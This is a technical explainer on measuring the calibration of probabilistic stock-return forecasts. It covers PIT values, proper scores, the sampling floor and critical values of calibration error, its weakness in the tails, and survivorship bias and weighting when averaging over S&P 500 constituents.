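# Calibration error of probabilistic stock-return forecasts: single stocks, portfolios and tails

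## Distribution forecasts of stock returns and what calibration means

A distribution forecast of a stock return assigns probabilities to all the possible returns, while an ordinary forecast gives a single best guess. Risk managers use distribution forecasts because they need to know how large a loss could be and how often to expect it, which a best guess doesn't show. Calibration is how closely the forecast probabilities match how often the outcomes actually occur.

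Suppose a stock closes today at $100 and a model forecasts its return for tomorrow, which is the percentage change from today's closing price to tomorrow's closing price plus any dividend. The forecast is a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2%. It gives a 5% probability to a return of −3.3% or worse, which would take the price to about $96.70 or lower. The 5% quantile of the forecast is therefore −3.3%.

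Checking whether the 5% quantile is right takes many days of returns, because on any single day the return either falls below it or does not. The model produces a new distribution every evening, with a new 5% quantile. If these quantiles are right, the return falls at or below that day's quantile on 5% of days. That is 12 or 13 days in a year of 250 trading days, though luck alone typically moves the count by three or four. Thirty such days in a year would be strong evidence that the model understates losses.

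The same check works at every probability level, and one transformation covers them all. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a forecast, F(x), is the probability of a return at or below x. The quantile at level p is the return at which F reaches p. Once the actual return y is known, its probability integral transform (PIT) value is F(y). In the example, a return of −1% has a PIT value of 0.31 and a return of −5% has one of 0.006. A return is at or below the p-quantile exactly when its PIT value is at or below p. So if the forecasts are right, the PIT values are uniform on 0 to 1, with 5% of them below 0.05, half below 0.5, and so on. Calibration error is the sum of the squared gaps between each level p and the share of PIT values at or below p.

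### Volatility, covariance and factors

The variance of a return is its average squared distance from its mean, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which finance usually calls volatility. GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) models update one series' volatility from its recent returns. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, simulate a GARCH model with typical values. Each day's variance is 0.01 plus 0.13 times the previous day's squared return plus 0.86 times the previous day's variance. A large move in either direction therefore widens the next forecast, and the effect takes months to fade.

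A forecast for more than one stock also has to cover how their returns move together. The covariance of two returns is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when the two stocks tend to rise and fall on the same days. For 500 stocks there are 500 variances and 124,750 covariances, far too many to estimate one by one from a few years of daily data. A factor model reduces the number of estimates by assuming that each stock's return comes from a few shared influences plus noise specific to that stock. If the only shared influence is the market, the covariance of two stocks is the product of their sensitivities to the market times the market's variance. All the variances and covariances can then be calculated from 1,001 numbers, which are a sensitivity and a noise variance for each stock and one variance for the market.

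Variances and covariances do not determine how often very large moves occur. That depends on the tails, which here are the parts of the distribution beyond the 5% or 1% level on either side. Two distributions can have the same variance while one assigns a crash a far higher probability.

### Two standards of calibration

The probability integral transform (PIT) goes back at least to Pearson in 1933, although statisticians usually credit Rosenblatt's 1952 paper. *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) proposed using it to judge forecasts, as part of an argument that only the forecasts and the outcomes should count, regardless of how the forecasts were made. Diebold and colleagues applied it to financial risk.

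Diebold and colleagues reasoned that no ranking of two wrong forecasts can satisfy every user, since one may need the mean of the distribution and another its spread, but that all users would prefer the true distribution to any other. They therefore asked whether a forecast is the true distribution, and proved that if it is, the PIT values of successive one-day forecasts are uniform and independent of one another. Forecasts can thus be tested by checking the shape of the PIT values' distribution and looking for patterns in their order.

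Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, named uniformity on its own "probabilistic calibration". Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, point out that when it holds, every interval between two forecast quantiles contains the outcome as often as the forecast implies.

Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, gave the name auto-calibration to a condition stronger than probabilistic calibration: given that the model issued a distribution F, the outcome follows F, so P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y. Probabilistic calibration pools all days, so errors on some days can offset errors on others, which auto-calibration doesn't allow between days with different forecasts. Auto-calibration is the better standard, but it is very hard to test because a model that updates its volatility daily hardly ever issues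 the same distribution twice, which leaves one outcome per distribution. Resin and colleagues consider checking it for real-valued outcomes very difficult, if not impossible.

Gneiting and colleagues illustrate how much the weaker standard can miss with a case they call the unfocused forecaster. Each day's outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, where μ is itself drawn that day from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the outcome's distribution as the forecast. The unfocused forecaster also sees μ but puts only half of the probability on that distribution. The other half goes to the same distribution shifted up or down by one unit, depending on a coin flip.

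This forecast is wrong every day. Outcomes fall below its 5% quantile on 9.0% of the days with the upward error and 1.0% of the days with the downward error. These rates average 5%, and the errors cancel exactly at every other level too. With outcomes measured from μ and Φ denoting the standard normal CDF, the upward forecast has the CDF ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] and the downward forecast has ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x + 1)]. If x is the p-quantile of the upward forecast, then x − 1 is the p-quantile of the downward one. The outcome falls below these two quantiles with probabilities Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1), whose average is ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)], which equals p by the choice of x.

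The PIT values are therefore uniform. They are also independent, because the coin toss and μ are drawn independently each day, so the forecast passes the second check of Diebold and colleagues. But it is not auto-calibrated: when its centre is at 2, for instance, there is an 88% chance that the coin pushed it up, and outcomes on such days average about 1.6 rather than 2.

Mitchell and Wallis (2008), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, objected that the example is unrealistic for time series and so a poor reason to call the existing checks inadequate. In practice, economists forecast series that depend on their own past, and Mitchell and Wallis treat uniform and independent PIT values together as complete calibration. The objection is partly valid for a single stock, because volatility depends on its own past and the independence check can detect a model that ignores this. Tsyplakov replied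 that the two checks suffice only when the forecast uses nothing but the history of the series itself. If other series carry information, the PIT values can be uniform and independent even though the forecast misuses that information. This can happen with a model of 500 stocks that forecasts each one partly from the behaviour of the rest.

### Sharpness and proper scores

A forecast can meet even the stronger standard and be of no use. Suppose a model forecasts the long-run distribution of the stock's returns every day, so that its 5% quantile is the same in a market panic as in a calm month. Over a long enough period, 5% of returns will fall below that quantile, and the same holds at every other level. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, note that such a forecast is ideal relative to no information, from which it follows that the forecast is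 auto-calibrated.

Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 returns from a GARCH process, estimated the long-run distribution from the first half and used it as the forecast for every return in the second half. The PIT values were almost perfectly uniform, and only their order revealed that the forecast had missed the changes in volatility.

The constant forecast lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of the forecast distribution. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Without that condition, a forecaster could sharpen the forecast in the opening example by halving the standard deviation from the correct 2% to 1%, but about 21% of returns would then fall below its 5% quantile.

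Proper scores combine the two properties in one number. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome, and it is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. The log score is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, the squared gap between the forecast CDF F and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome y, added up over all x. It has the same unit as the return, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, list both as strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution attains the minimum expected penalty. Scores can therefore distinguish between forecasts that PIT values cannot, as the table shows for 10,000 simulated outcomes from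 Gneiting and colleagues' experiment. A poor score is not enough to tell whether the forecast was too wide, too narrow or off-centre, and *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds that the ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on the choice of score.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Width of the 90% interval | Log score (lower is better) | CRPS (lower is better) |
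|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Constant long-run distribution | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

### Reading a PIT histogram

The usual tool for finding out what is wrong with a forecast is a histogram of its PIT values. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. With 20 bins, about 5% of days fall in each bin if the forecast is calibrated, so the histogram is flat apart from noise.

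A U shape, with too many values near 0 and 1, usually means the forecast distributions are too narrow, so returns fall too often in their tails. A hump in the middle means the distributions are too wide. A tilt suggests bias. If the bars are tallest on the left, returns have been lower than forecast.

Stock returns often produce a mixture of these shapes. Diebold and colleagues forecast daily returns of the S&P 500 index for 1979 to 1995 (4,298 days). When they used the same normal distribution for every day, the histogram of PIT values had what they call a butterfly shape, with a bump in the middle and a wing at each end. This is because returns are close to zero, and also far from zero, more often than a normal distribution implies. A GARCH model with normal shocks, fitted to returns from 1962 to 1978, removed the patterns over time in the PIT values that came from ignoring changes in volatility,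 but the histogram still had a slight butterfly shape. Replacing the normal shocks with Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails, improved the histogram a little further.

These readings are rules of thumb. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned weather forecasters, who use a close relative of the PIT histogram, that a U shape can also come from forecasts that are too high on some days and too low on others. Hamill also gave an example in which unreliable forecasts produce a flat histogram. In the version that Gneiting and colleagues analysed, one of three students, chosen at random, makes each day's forecast. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the third's have a variance of 1.69 where 1 is right. The share of PIT values below any level differs from that level by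 at most 0.0032. The gap is largest near the 3% and 97% levels, where sampling noise takes about 2,700 trading days, or 11 years, to shrink to the same size.

### From one stock to five hundred

A model of 500 stocks yields 500 series of PIT values, one for each stock. These series test each stock's forecast separately, but every one of those forecasts can be correct while the covariances are wrong. PIT values offer no direct test of the joint forecast because, as *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (2022) explains, the uniformity result for one variable has no counterpart for several variables together. Diebold and colleagues suggested taking the variables one at a time and forecasting each given those before it. However, the results depend on the order, and 500 stocks have more than 10^1134 possible orders. A portfolio is simpler to test because it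 turns the joint forecast into a forecast of one return, with one PIT value a day.

A histogram with 20 bins can miss errors in the extremes, because every loss beyond the 5% quantile falls into the first bin, whether the stock lost 4% that day or 40%. A finer histogram helps only as far as there are enough days to fill its bins. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that the ordinary notions of calibration do not in general imply calibration in the tail.

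## How calibration error is computed and how large it is by chance

Nobody can inspect 500 PIT histograms for every version of a model, so researchers condense each one into a single number. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed the number that later work on stock returns adopted. Their main subject was a way of recalibrating forecasts with isotonic regression, and they wanted a score that would show whether it worked. For m probability levels p₁, …, p_m they defined

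calibration error = Σⱼ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²,

where p̂ⱼ is the share of PIT values at or below pⱼ and wⱼ is a weight. They set every weight to 1 in their experiments. As an alternative they suggested weights proportional to the number of PIT values at or below each level, so that levels with little data count for less. That would be a poor choice for stock returns, because the levels with few PIT values below them are the ones that describe large losses.

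Tepelyan and Gopal (2023), in *Generative Machine Learning for Multivariate Equity Returns*, applied the formula to forecasts for the members of the S&P 500. They kept the weights at 1 and used 100 evenly spaced levels. Gopal (2024), in *NeuralFactors*, did the same. For returns, then, the formula is

calibration error = Σⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)², with j running from 1 to 100.

"Evenly spaced" could mean, for example, 1%, 2%, …, 100% or 0.5%, 1.5%, …, 99.5%. The figures below use the first grid, but the choice rarely changes a score by more than about 1%.

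### A worked example

This example uses ten days and five levels. Suppose the forecast for every day is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2%. Sorted from lowest to highest, the ten returns are −2.6%, −1.0%, −0.6%, −0.2%, 0.0%, 0.3%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.2% and 2.8%. Dividing each by 2% and applying the standard normal CDF, Φ, gives PIT values of 0.10, 0.31, 0.38, 0.46, 0.50, 0.56, 0.62, 0.66, 0.73 and 0.92. The next step is to count how many PIT values lie below each level.

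| Level | PIT values below it | Share | Level minus share | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.03. Too few returns fell below the low levels and too few above the high ones, which suggests that the forecast was too wide. A forecast that was too narrow by a similar amount would have the same calibration error but gaps of the opposite sign, so the signs are needed to distinguish the two cases.

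### How large an error each score represents

With 100 levels, the score can run from 0 to about 33, the value for a forecast so far above the outcomes that every PIT value is 0. If the forecast is so wide that every PIT value is close to 0.5, the score is about 8.3. Serious models of stock returns score far lower, usually between 0.01 and 1. Such scores are easier to interpret after taking the square root and dividing by 10, which gives the root-mean-square gap between a level and the share of PIT values below it. A score of 0.10 corresponds to a typical gap of 3.2 percentage points.

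Normal returns make it possible to translate the score into errors of volatility and mean. Suppose the true standard deviation is σ and the forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of sσ. Measured from its mean, the return is σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and its PIT value is Φ(Z/s). Let z_p be the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The PIT value is below p exactly when Z is below s·z_p, so

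P(PIT below p) = Φ(s·z_p).

If the forecast volatility is 1.2 times the true volatility, 2.4% of returns fall below the forecast's 5% quantile and 15.6% fall below its 20% quantile. The gap between a quantile's level and the share of returns below it is largest near the 18% and 82% levels, at 4.4 percentage points.

The sum of the squared gaps over 100 levels is very close to 100 times the integral of (Φ(s·z_p) − p)² over p from 0 to 1. Expanding the square leaves three expectations of the form E[Φ(aZ)Φ(bZ)], each of which equals 1/4 + arcsin(ab/√((1 + a²)(1 + b²)))/2π. After some simplification the score is

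100 × { [arcsin(s²/(1 + s²)) + arcsin(1/(1 + s²))]/2π − 1/6 }.

This gives 0.10 for s = 1.2 and 0.34 for s = 1.4. Replacing s with 1/s swaps the two arcsines, so a volatility forecast that is too low by a given factor scores the same as one that is too high by that factor. A risk manager would be unlikely to treat the two as equal, since only the low forecast understates losses.

If a forecast has the right volatility but its mean is δ standard deviations too high, the PIT value is Φ(Z − δ), and P(PIT below p) = Φ(z_p + δ). With δ = 0.2, the sum of squared gaps is 0.37, slightly more than for a forecast whose volatility is 40% too high.

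An error of 0.2 standard deviations in the mean is unrealistic for a single stock. If the stock's daily volatility is 2%, that error is 0.4% a day, or about 100% a year. For a small error of δ standard deviations in the mean, the score is roughly 9.2δ². Forecasting a mean of zero for a stock that actually earns 0.05% a day (12.5% a year) therefore gives a score of only 0.006. The same error gives a score of 0.023 if daily volatility is 1%, which is more typical of a diversified portfolio. For a small relative error ε in volatility, the score is about 3.1ε².

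### The sampling floor

Even a perfect forecast has a positive score, because the test period is finite. Take N days with independent PIT values, each uniform on 0 to 1. The number of PIT values below the level p then has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The share p̂ has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N, and this variance is the expected squared gap. Adding it up over the levels 0.01, 0.02, …, 1.00 gives

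expected score = (1/N) Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) = 16.665/N.

The constant is close to 100/6 because p(1 − p) averages 1/6 between 0 and 1. In the worked example, with five levels and ten days, the same sum is 0.8/10 = 0.08. The score of 0.03 was therefore better than a perfect forecast gets on average, and the pattern in the signs was no evidence that the forecast was too wide.

Tepelyan and Gopal tuned their model on 2014 to 2018, which had 1,258 trading days. Over that many days, a perfect forecast has a calibration error of 0.013 on average. A 7% error in the forecast volatility would add about another 0.013.

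If the forecast is wrong, its score is the sum of squared gaps that would remain in an infinitely long test, plus sampling noise close to 16.7/N. The same forecast, with volatility 1.2 times the truth, therefore scores about 0.16 on average in one year of 250 days, 0.11 in 1,258 days and 0.10 in 5,000 days. Subtracting 16.7/N from each score corrects for this noise when comparing test periods of different lengths.

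### From calibration error to a significance test

Testing whether a particular score is too high to be luck requires the whole distribution of a perfect forecast's score, so subtracting the average isn't enough. Statisticians worked out that distribution long before anyone applied the formula to machine learning. The Cramér–von Mises statistic, W², measures the distance between a sample's distribution and a hypothesised one. For PIT values, it is N times the integral of (p̂(p) − p)² over p, where p̂(p) is the share of PIT values at or below p.

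Choulakian, Lockhart and Stephens, in *Cramér-von Mises statistics for discrete distributions*, gave a version for data sorted into k cells. With k equally likely cells, W² is N/k times the sum of the squared gaps at the upper edges of the cells. The 100 levels of the calibration error are the upper edges of 100 such cells, so

calibration error = 100 W²/N.

*Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) likewise describes the approach of Kuleshov and colleagues as a test based on the Cramér–von Mises distance.

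When the hypothesis is true, W² exceeds 0.461 in 5% of samples and 0.743 in 1%, according to the standard tables. These values are for the continuous statistic, but Choulakian and colleagues showed that the discrete version converges to it as the number of cells grows, and with 100 cells the difference is negligible. They also found by simulation that the tabulated values for a given number of cells are accurate with as few as ten observations. Multiplying the W² values by 100/N gives critical values for the calibration error. The table also gives the median, which comes from a W² of 0.119.

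| Days in the test | Median score of a perfect forecast | Average score | Exceeded with 5% probability | Exceeded with 1% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 1,008 (2019 to 2022) | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.074 |
| 1,258 (2014 to 2018) | 0.0095 | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.059 |
| 2,500 | 0.0048 | 0.0067 | 0.018 | 0.030 |

The 5% critical value is nearly three times the average because the 100 gaps are far from independent, so the noise in their squares averages out less than it otherwise would. A PIT value of 0.30 counts towards every level above 0.30, so neighbouring levels share most of their data. Choulakian and colleagues give the covariance of the gaps at levels p and q as (min(p, q) − pq)/N and use it to write W² as a weighted sum of independent squared normal variables. With many cells the weights approach 1/π², 1/(4π²), 1/(9π²) and so on. The first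 weight accounts for 61% of the average. It corresponds to a pattern in which all the gaps have the same sign, as they do when returns in the test period happened to be generally higher or lower than forecast. A large part of a perfect forecast's score therefore comes from chance in the general direction of the market or the stock.

The test is not very sensitive to errors in volatility. Over 1,258 days, the forecast volatility has to be wrong by about 9% before the average score reaches the 5% critical value. If returns were normal, one could estimate their volatility from the same data with a standard error of about 2%, and a direct comparison would detect much smaller errors. The calibration error has the advantage of responding to errors of any shape, at least in the middle of the distribution.

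### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

Several measures are called calibration error. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, write the general form as the average, over M levels, of |pⱼ − p̂ⱼ| raised to a power, which is 1 in some papers and 2 in others. They list the 2018 paper by Kuleshov and colleagues among those that average squared gaps, but with all weights equal to 1, that paper's formula gives the sum, which is M times the average. With 100 levels, the sum is therefore 100 times as large. Dheur and Ben Taieb use absolute gaps, as does *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (2024), which averages them over 100 levels.

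The number of levels matters as much as the choice between sum and average. A sum over ten levels is about a tenth of a sum over 100, because it has a tenth as many terms, each about the same size. The table shows four measures of the same forecasts of normal returns. The first three rows leave out sampling noise, and the last row is an average over many test periods.

| Forecast | Sum of squares, 100 levels | Sum of squares, 10 levels | Average square, 100 levels | Average absolute gap, 100 levels |
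|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility 1.2 times the truth | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.029 |
| Volatility 1.4 times the truth | 0.34 | 0.033 | 0.0034 | 0.053 |
| Mean wrong by 0.2 standard deviations | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0.0037 | 0.056 |
| Perfect, tested on 1,258 days | 0.013 | 0.0013 | 0.00013 | 0.0088 |

The first three columns can be converted into each other, at least approximately, but no fixed factor converts squared gaps into absolute ones. For example, going from 1.2 to 1.4 times the true volatility multiplies the squared measures by 3.3 but the absolute measure by only 1.8. Noise also shrinks more slowly in the absolute measure, as 1/√N instead of 1/N, so a perfect forecast looks closer to a bad one.

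Kuleshov and colleagues did not fix the number of levels in their formula, and they drew their plots with ten intervals. The smallest of their eight standard datasets has 194 examples, and they held out a quarter of each dataset for testing, which leaves about 48 test examples in the smallest. With that few, a perfect forecast would by chance score 0.34 on average with 100 levels and 0.034 with ten. No recalibrated forecast in their table of results scores above 0.083, so they probably used far fewer than 100 levels for it. If so, their scores are not on the same scale as those for S&P 500 returns, even though the papers on stocks cite Kuleshov and colleagues for the formula.

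A measure without ready-made critical values can still be compared with a simulated baseline. Dheur and Ben Taieb simulated uniform PIT values, computed the measure from them, and plotted the result next to each model's actual score. To test significance, they simulated 10,000 average scores under perfect calibration and counted how many exceeded the observed average. *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization* (2025) uses the same procedure for models with several outputs. On some of its 18 datasets, the observed average exceeded all 10,000 simulated ones. The procedure would work equally well for stocks and takes only a few lines of code.

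### Dependent days

The floor and the critical values assume that PIT values are independent from day to day. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that this holds for one-day forecasts that use all the available information. The assumption can fail when a forecast ignores some information or is made more than one day ahead.

Let ρₖ be the correlation between the events "PIT value below p" on two days that are k days apart. Over a long test the variance of the share p̂ is approximately

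[p(1 − p)/N] × (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + …).

Positive correlations raise the variance at every level where they occur, which raises the expected score. Gleser and Moore (1983), in *The Effect of Dependence on Chi-Squared and Empiric Distribution Tests of Fit*, proved the corresponding result for significance tests. Under a condition of positive dependence, a large class of tests, including the Cramér–von Mises test, rejects a true hypothesis too often when used with critical values for independent data.

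Suppose a stock's volatility alternates between 1% and 2%, in spells that last 50 trading days on average, and a forecaster issues the long-run distribution every day. The PIT values are uniform in the long run, but they cluster towards 0 and 1 during volatile spells and towards the middle during calm ones. A five-year test period contains only about 25 spells. For normal returns within each spell, the average score over 1,258 days is about 0.025, nearly twice the floor for independent days. The excess reflects how many volatile spells the period happened to contain. The forecast does miss the changes in volatility, but a high score here would not show that the long-run distribution was miscalibrated.

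Overlapping returns have a stronger effect. If a model forecasts the return over the next five days each day, consecutive outcomes share four of their five days, so even a perfect forecast has dependent PIT values. If daily returns are independent and normal, a perfect forecast's average score is 3.6 times as high as it would be with independent outcomes. For 1,258 forecasts, that average is 0.048, above the 5% critical value of 0.037. Using only every fifth forecast restores independence but discards four-fifths of the data.

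Weather forecasters face the same difficulty with forecasts issued several days ahead. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) explains why the standard goodness-of-fit test is not justified in general for rank histograms of such forecasts, and develops tests that remain valid under dependence. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) proposes three tests of uniformity for dependent PIT values. Each tests every observation separately, then combines the p-values using a method that allows for their dependence.

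### Simulated distribution functions

Many machine-learning models have no formula for their CDF. Tepelyan and Gopal's model, for example, draws market factors at random and then draws each stock's return given those factors. One can estimate the PIT value of an actual return as the share of the model's simulated returns that lie below it.

Estimating PIT values from a finite number of draws adds very little to the score as long as the model makes new draws each day. With S draws from a perfect forecast, the actual return is equally likely to take any of the S + 1 positions among them, so the estimated PIT values are evenly distributed over 0, 1/S, 2/S, …, 1. The only distortion comes from these steps, which add about 0.003 to the score with 100 draws and 0.00003 with 1,000. Kuleshov and colleagues count PIT values at or below each level, whereas Tepelyan and Gopal count only those strictly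 below. The difference can matter only when a PIT value falls exactly on a level, which is common with 100 draws and rare with 100,000.

Reusing the same draws every day is riskier. If a programmer generates 1,000 standardised returns once and rescales them each day to the current volatility, any accidental gap or cluster among them distorts every day's forecast in the same way, and a longer test doesn't reduce the distortion. The expected score of an otherwise perfect model becomes about 16.7/N + 16.7/S, where N is the number of days in the test and S is the number of draws. With 1,000 draws the second term is 0.017, which is more than the sampling floor for 1,258 days. With 100,000 draws it is 0.0002.

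### Why the score barely registers the tails

Leaving aside sampling noise, a forecast that is exactly right at every level from 5% to 95% can score at most 0.010, however wrong its tails are. Its gap is zero at those levels, so only the tails add to the score. At a level p below 5%, the share of PIT values below p must be between 0 and 5%, because exactly 5% of PIT values lie below the 5% level. The gap is therefore at most p or 0.05 − p, whichever is larger, which is 0.04 at the 1% level, 0.03 at 2%, 0.03 at 3% and 0.04 at 4%. The squares of these gaps add up to 0.005, and the upper tail can add the same amount.

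Over 1,258 days, a perfect forecast has an average calibration error of 0.013 by chance alone. Even the worst possible tail forecasts therefore add less to the error than chance does, and the same holds for any test of up to 1,666 days.

The real limit is even lower, since no forecast can have the largest gap at all four levels at once. The share of PIT values below a level cannot fall as the level rises, so if it is already 5% at the 1% level it must also be 5% at 2%, 3% and 4%. The gaps are then 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and their squares add up to 0.003. Going through the other possibilities shows that no arrangement gives more than this for one tail, or 0.006 for both. (On the grid 0.5%, 1.5%, …, 99.5% the limit is 0.008.)

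In that worst case, every return below the forecast's 5% quantile is also below its 1% quantile. The 1% value at risk is the loss that should be exceeded on 1% of days according to the forecast, but here losses exceed it on 5% of days. That means 12 or 13 such losses in a year of 250 trading days, where the forecast implies two or three. Counting them would show within a year that the forecast is wrong. Even with both tails this wrong, the calibration error would take about 4,900 days, or nearly 20 years, to reach the 5% critical value on average.

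The limit falls quickly for errors further out in the tails. In a tail of probability α, there are about 100α levels and each gap is at most α, so the largest possible contribution to the score shrinks in proportion to α³. Errors confined to the outermost 1% on each side contribute nothing on this grid, because the only level beyond 1% or 99% is 100%, where the gap is always zero for a continuous forecast. Choulakian and colleagues recommend a different statistic, A², partly because it is effective at detecting changes in the tail. It divides each squared gap by p(1 − p), which gives the outer levels more weight.

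A forecast with the wrong tails usually has errors in the middle of the distribution too, and the calibration error can detect those. Suppose returns follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than the normal, and the forecast is a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance. The calibration error is then about 0.13, well above the 1% critical value for five years of data. Only about a thousandth of it comes from levels below 5% or above 95%. The rest comes from the middle, where the butterfly-shaped PIT histogram has its bump.

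This indirect signal can also mislead. Suppose the modeller reduces all the forecast volatilities by 15%. The normal distribution then fits the middle of the t distribution much better, and the score falls from about 0.13 to 0.017. But the fit in the tails gets worse. The share of days with returns below the forecast's 1% quantile rises from 1.5% to 2.4%, and the share below the 0.1% quantile rises from 0.6% to 1.0%, ten times the stated probability. Over 1,258 days, the adjusted forecast would score about 0.03 on average with sampling noise included, so it would usually pass the 5% test. Anyone choosing between the two forecasts by calibration error would pick the one that understates large losses more.

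Gopal found that NeuralFactors forecast covariances better than rival models but did not have the same lead on calibration error, and inferred from this that the model had not completely captured the tails. Given the limits above, a score far above both 0.010 and the sampling floor has to come mainly from levels between 5% and 95%, where a wrong volatility or a wrong mean would raise it just as well. The inference may well be true, since heavy tails and a misfit in the middle often occur together.

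## Averaging the error over stocks that enter and leave the index

A model of the S&P 500 has a separate calibration error for each stock, and researchers usually report the average. The meaning of this average depends on which stocks are included each day and how much weight each one gets.

### Point-in-time membership

The members of an index change often. Preston (2025), in *Quarterly Changes May Not Be Constant*, counts nearly 800 constituent changes in the S&P 500 since 1995. Gopal found only 324 stocks that had stayed in the index from the beginning of 2014 to the end of 2023. A point-in-time universe contains, for each day, the stocks that were in the index that day. Gopal uses one, as do Tepelyan and Gopal.

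The easy alternative is to test the model on the past returns of today's index members. On December 21, 2026, Cheniere Energy and Roivant Sciences will replace Alexandria Real Estate Equities and Mosaic, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Set to Add Cheniere Energy and Roivant Sciences* (2026). A researcher who downloads the list after that date and tests a model on 2014 to 2018 would score forecasts for Cheniere in all five years and none for Mosaic.

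Such a list favours companies that have done well, since a company has to be large to stay in the index. Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann (2008), in *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect for 2001 to 2006. An equal-weighted portfolio of the index's members at the end of the period earned 6.4% a year, compared with 2.3% for a similar portfolio of the members at the start. They attribute the bias to databases, most of which did not record changes in membership. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which tests trading strategies, still uses a fixed current list with only eight stocks that leave partway through, and names this as a limitation. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, warn that using today's members overstates returns and understates risk.

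The overstated returns have little effect on calibration error. A difference of 4.1 percentage points a year is 0.016% a day, which would add only about 0.0006 to the score of a stock with a daily volatility of 2%. The missing losses are more serious. Five years of 500 stocks give 629,000 stock-days, so losses to which a correct forecast gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 should occur about 63 times. If every stock with such a loss later left the index, a test on today's members would include none of these losses. In a test of the tails, the correct forecast would then seem to overstate the risk of a crash, and a forecast that gave crashes far too little probability would score better.

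Stocks also leave an index for reasons other than failure. Preston attributes about 70% of S&P 500 deletions since 1995 to corporate events such as mergers and acquisitions. A takeover target's stock usually jumps on news of the bid and then barely moves until the deal closes, and the price histories of today's members include few such episodes. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (Ranse, 2026) estimates that, of the 1,437 stocks that were ever in an Indian small-cap index, 33.1% left because they had grown too large, 33.2% because they had shrunk, and 16.1% through delisting. Ranse had to reconstruct the membership from the value of shares traded each day, which fluctuates more than market value, so the estimates probably overstate how many stocks left.

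### Weighting by days in the index

Point-in-time membership gives some stocks very short histories. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Solstice Advance Materials and Qnity Electronics Set to Join S&P 500* (2025) announced that Solstice, a spin-off from Honeywell, would join the index on October 30, 2025. On December 22, after 36 trading days, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) moved it to a small-cap index. Over 36 days, a perfect forecast has an average calibration error of 16.665/36 = 0.46. This is higher than the 0.34 that a forecast with volatility 40% too high has in a test long enough for noise not to matter.

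Tepelyan and Gopal therefore weight each stock by the number of days it was in the index. If stock i has nᵢ days and a calibration error of Cᵢ, and D is the total number of stock-days, then

per-stock error = Σᵢ (nᵢ/D) Cᵢ.

A perfect forecast for stock i scores 16.665/nᵢ on average. Multiplying by the weight nᵢ/D cancels nᵢ, so every stock adds the same expected noise, 16.665/D, however long it was a member. For K stocks, the sampling floor is

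16.665 × K/D,

or 16.665 divided by the average number of days per stock.

Suppose 500 stocks are present for all 1,258 days of a test and another 50 for 60 days each. Then K is 550, D is 632,000, and perfect forecasts have an average per-stock error of about 0.015 when stocks are weighted by their number of days. With equal weights, the average is (500 × 0.0132 + 50 × 0.278)/550, or about 0.037. The 50 stocks with only 60 days account for two-thirds of this average but less than 0.5% of the data.

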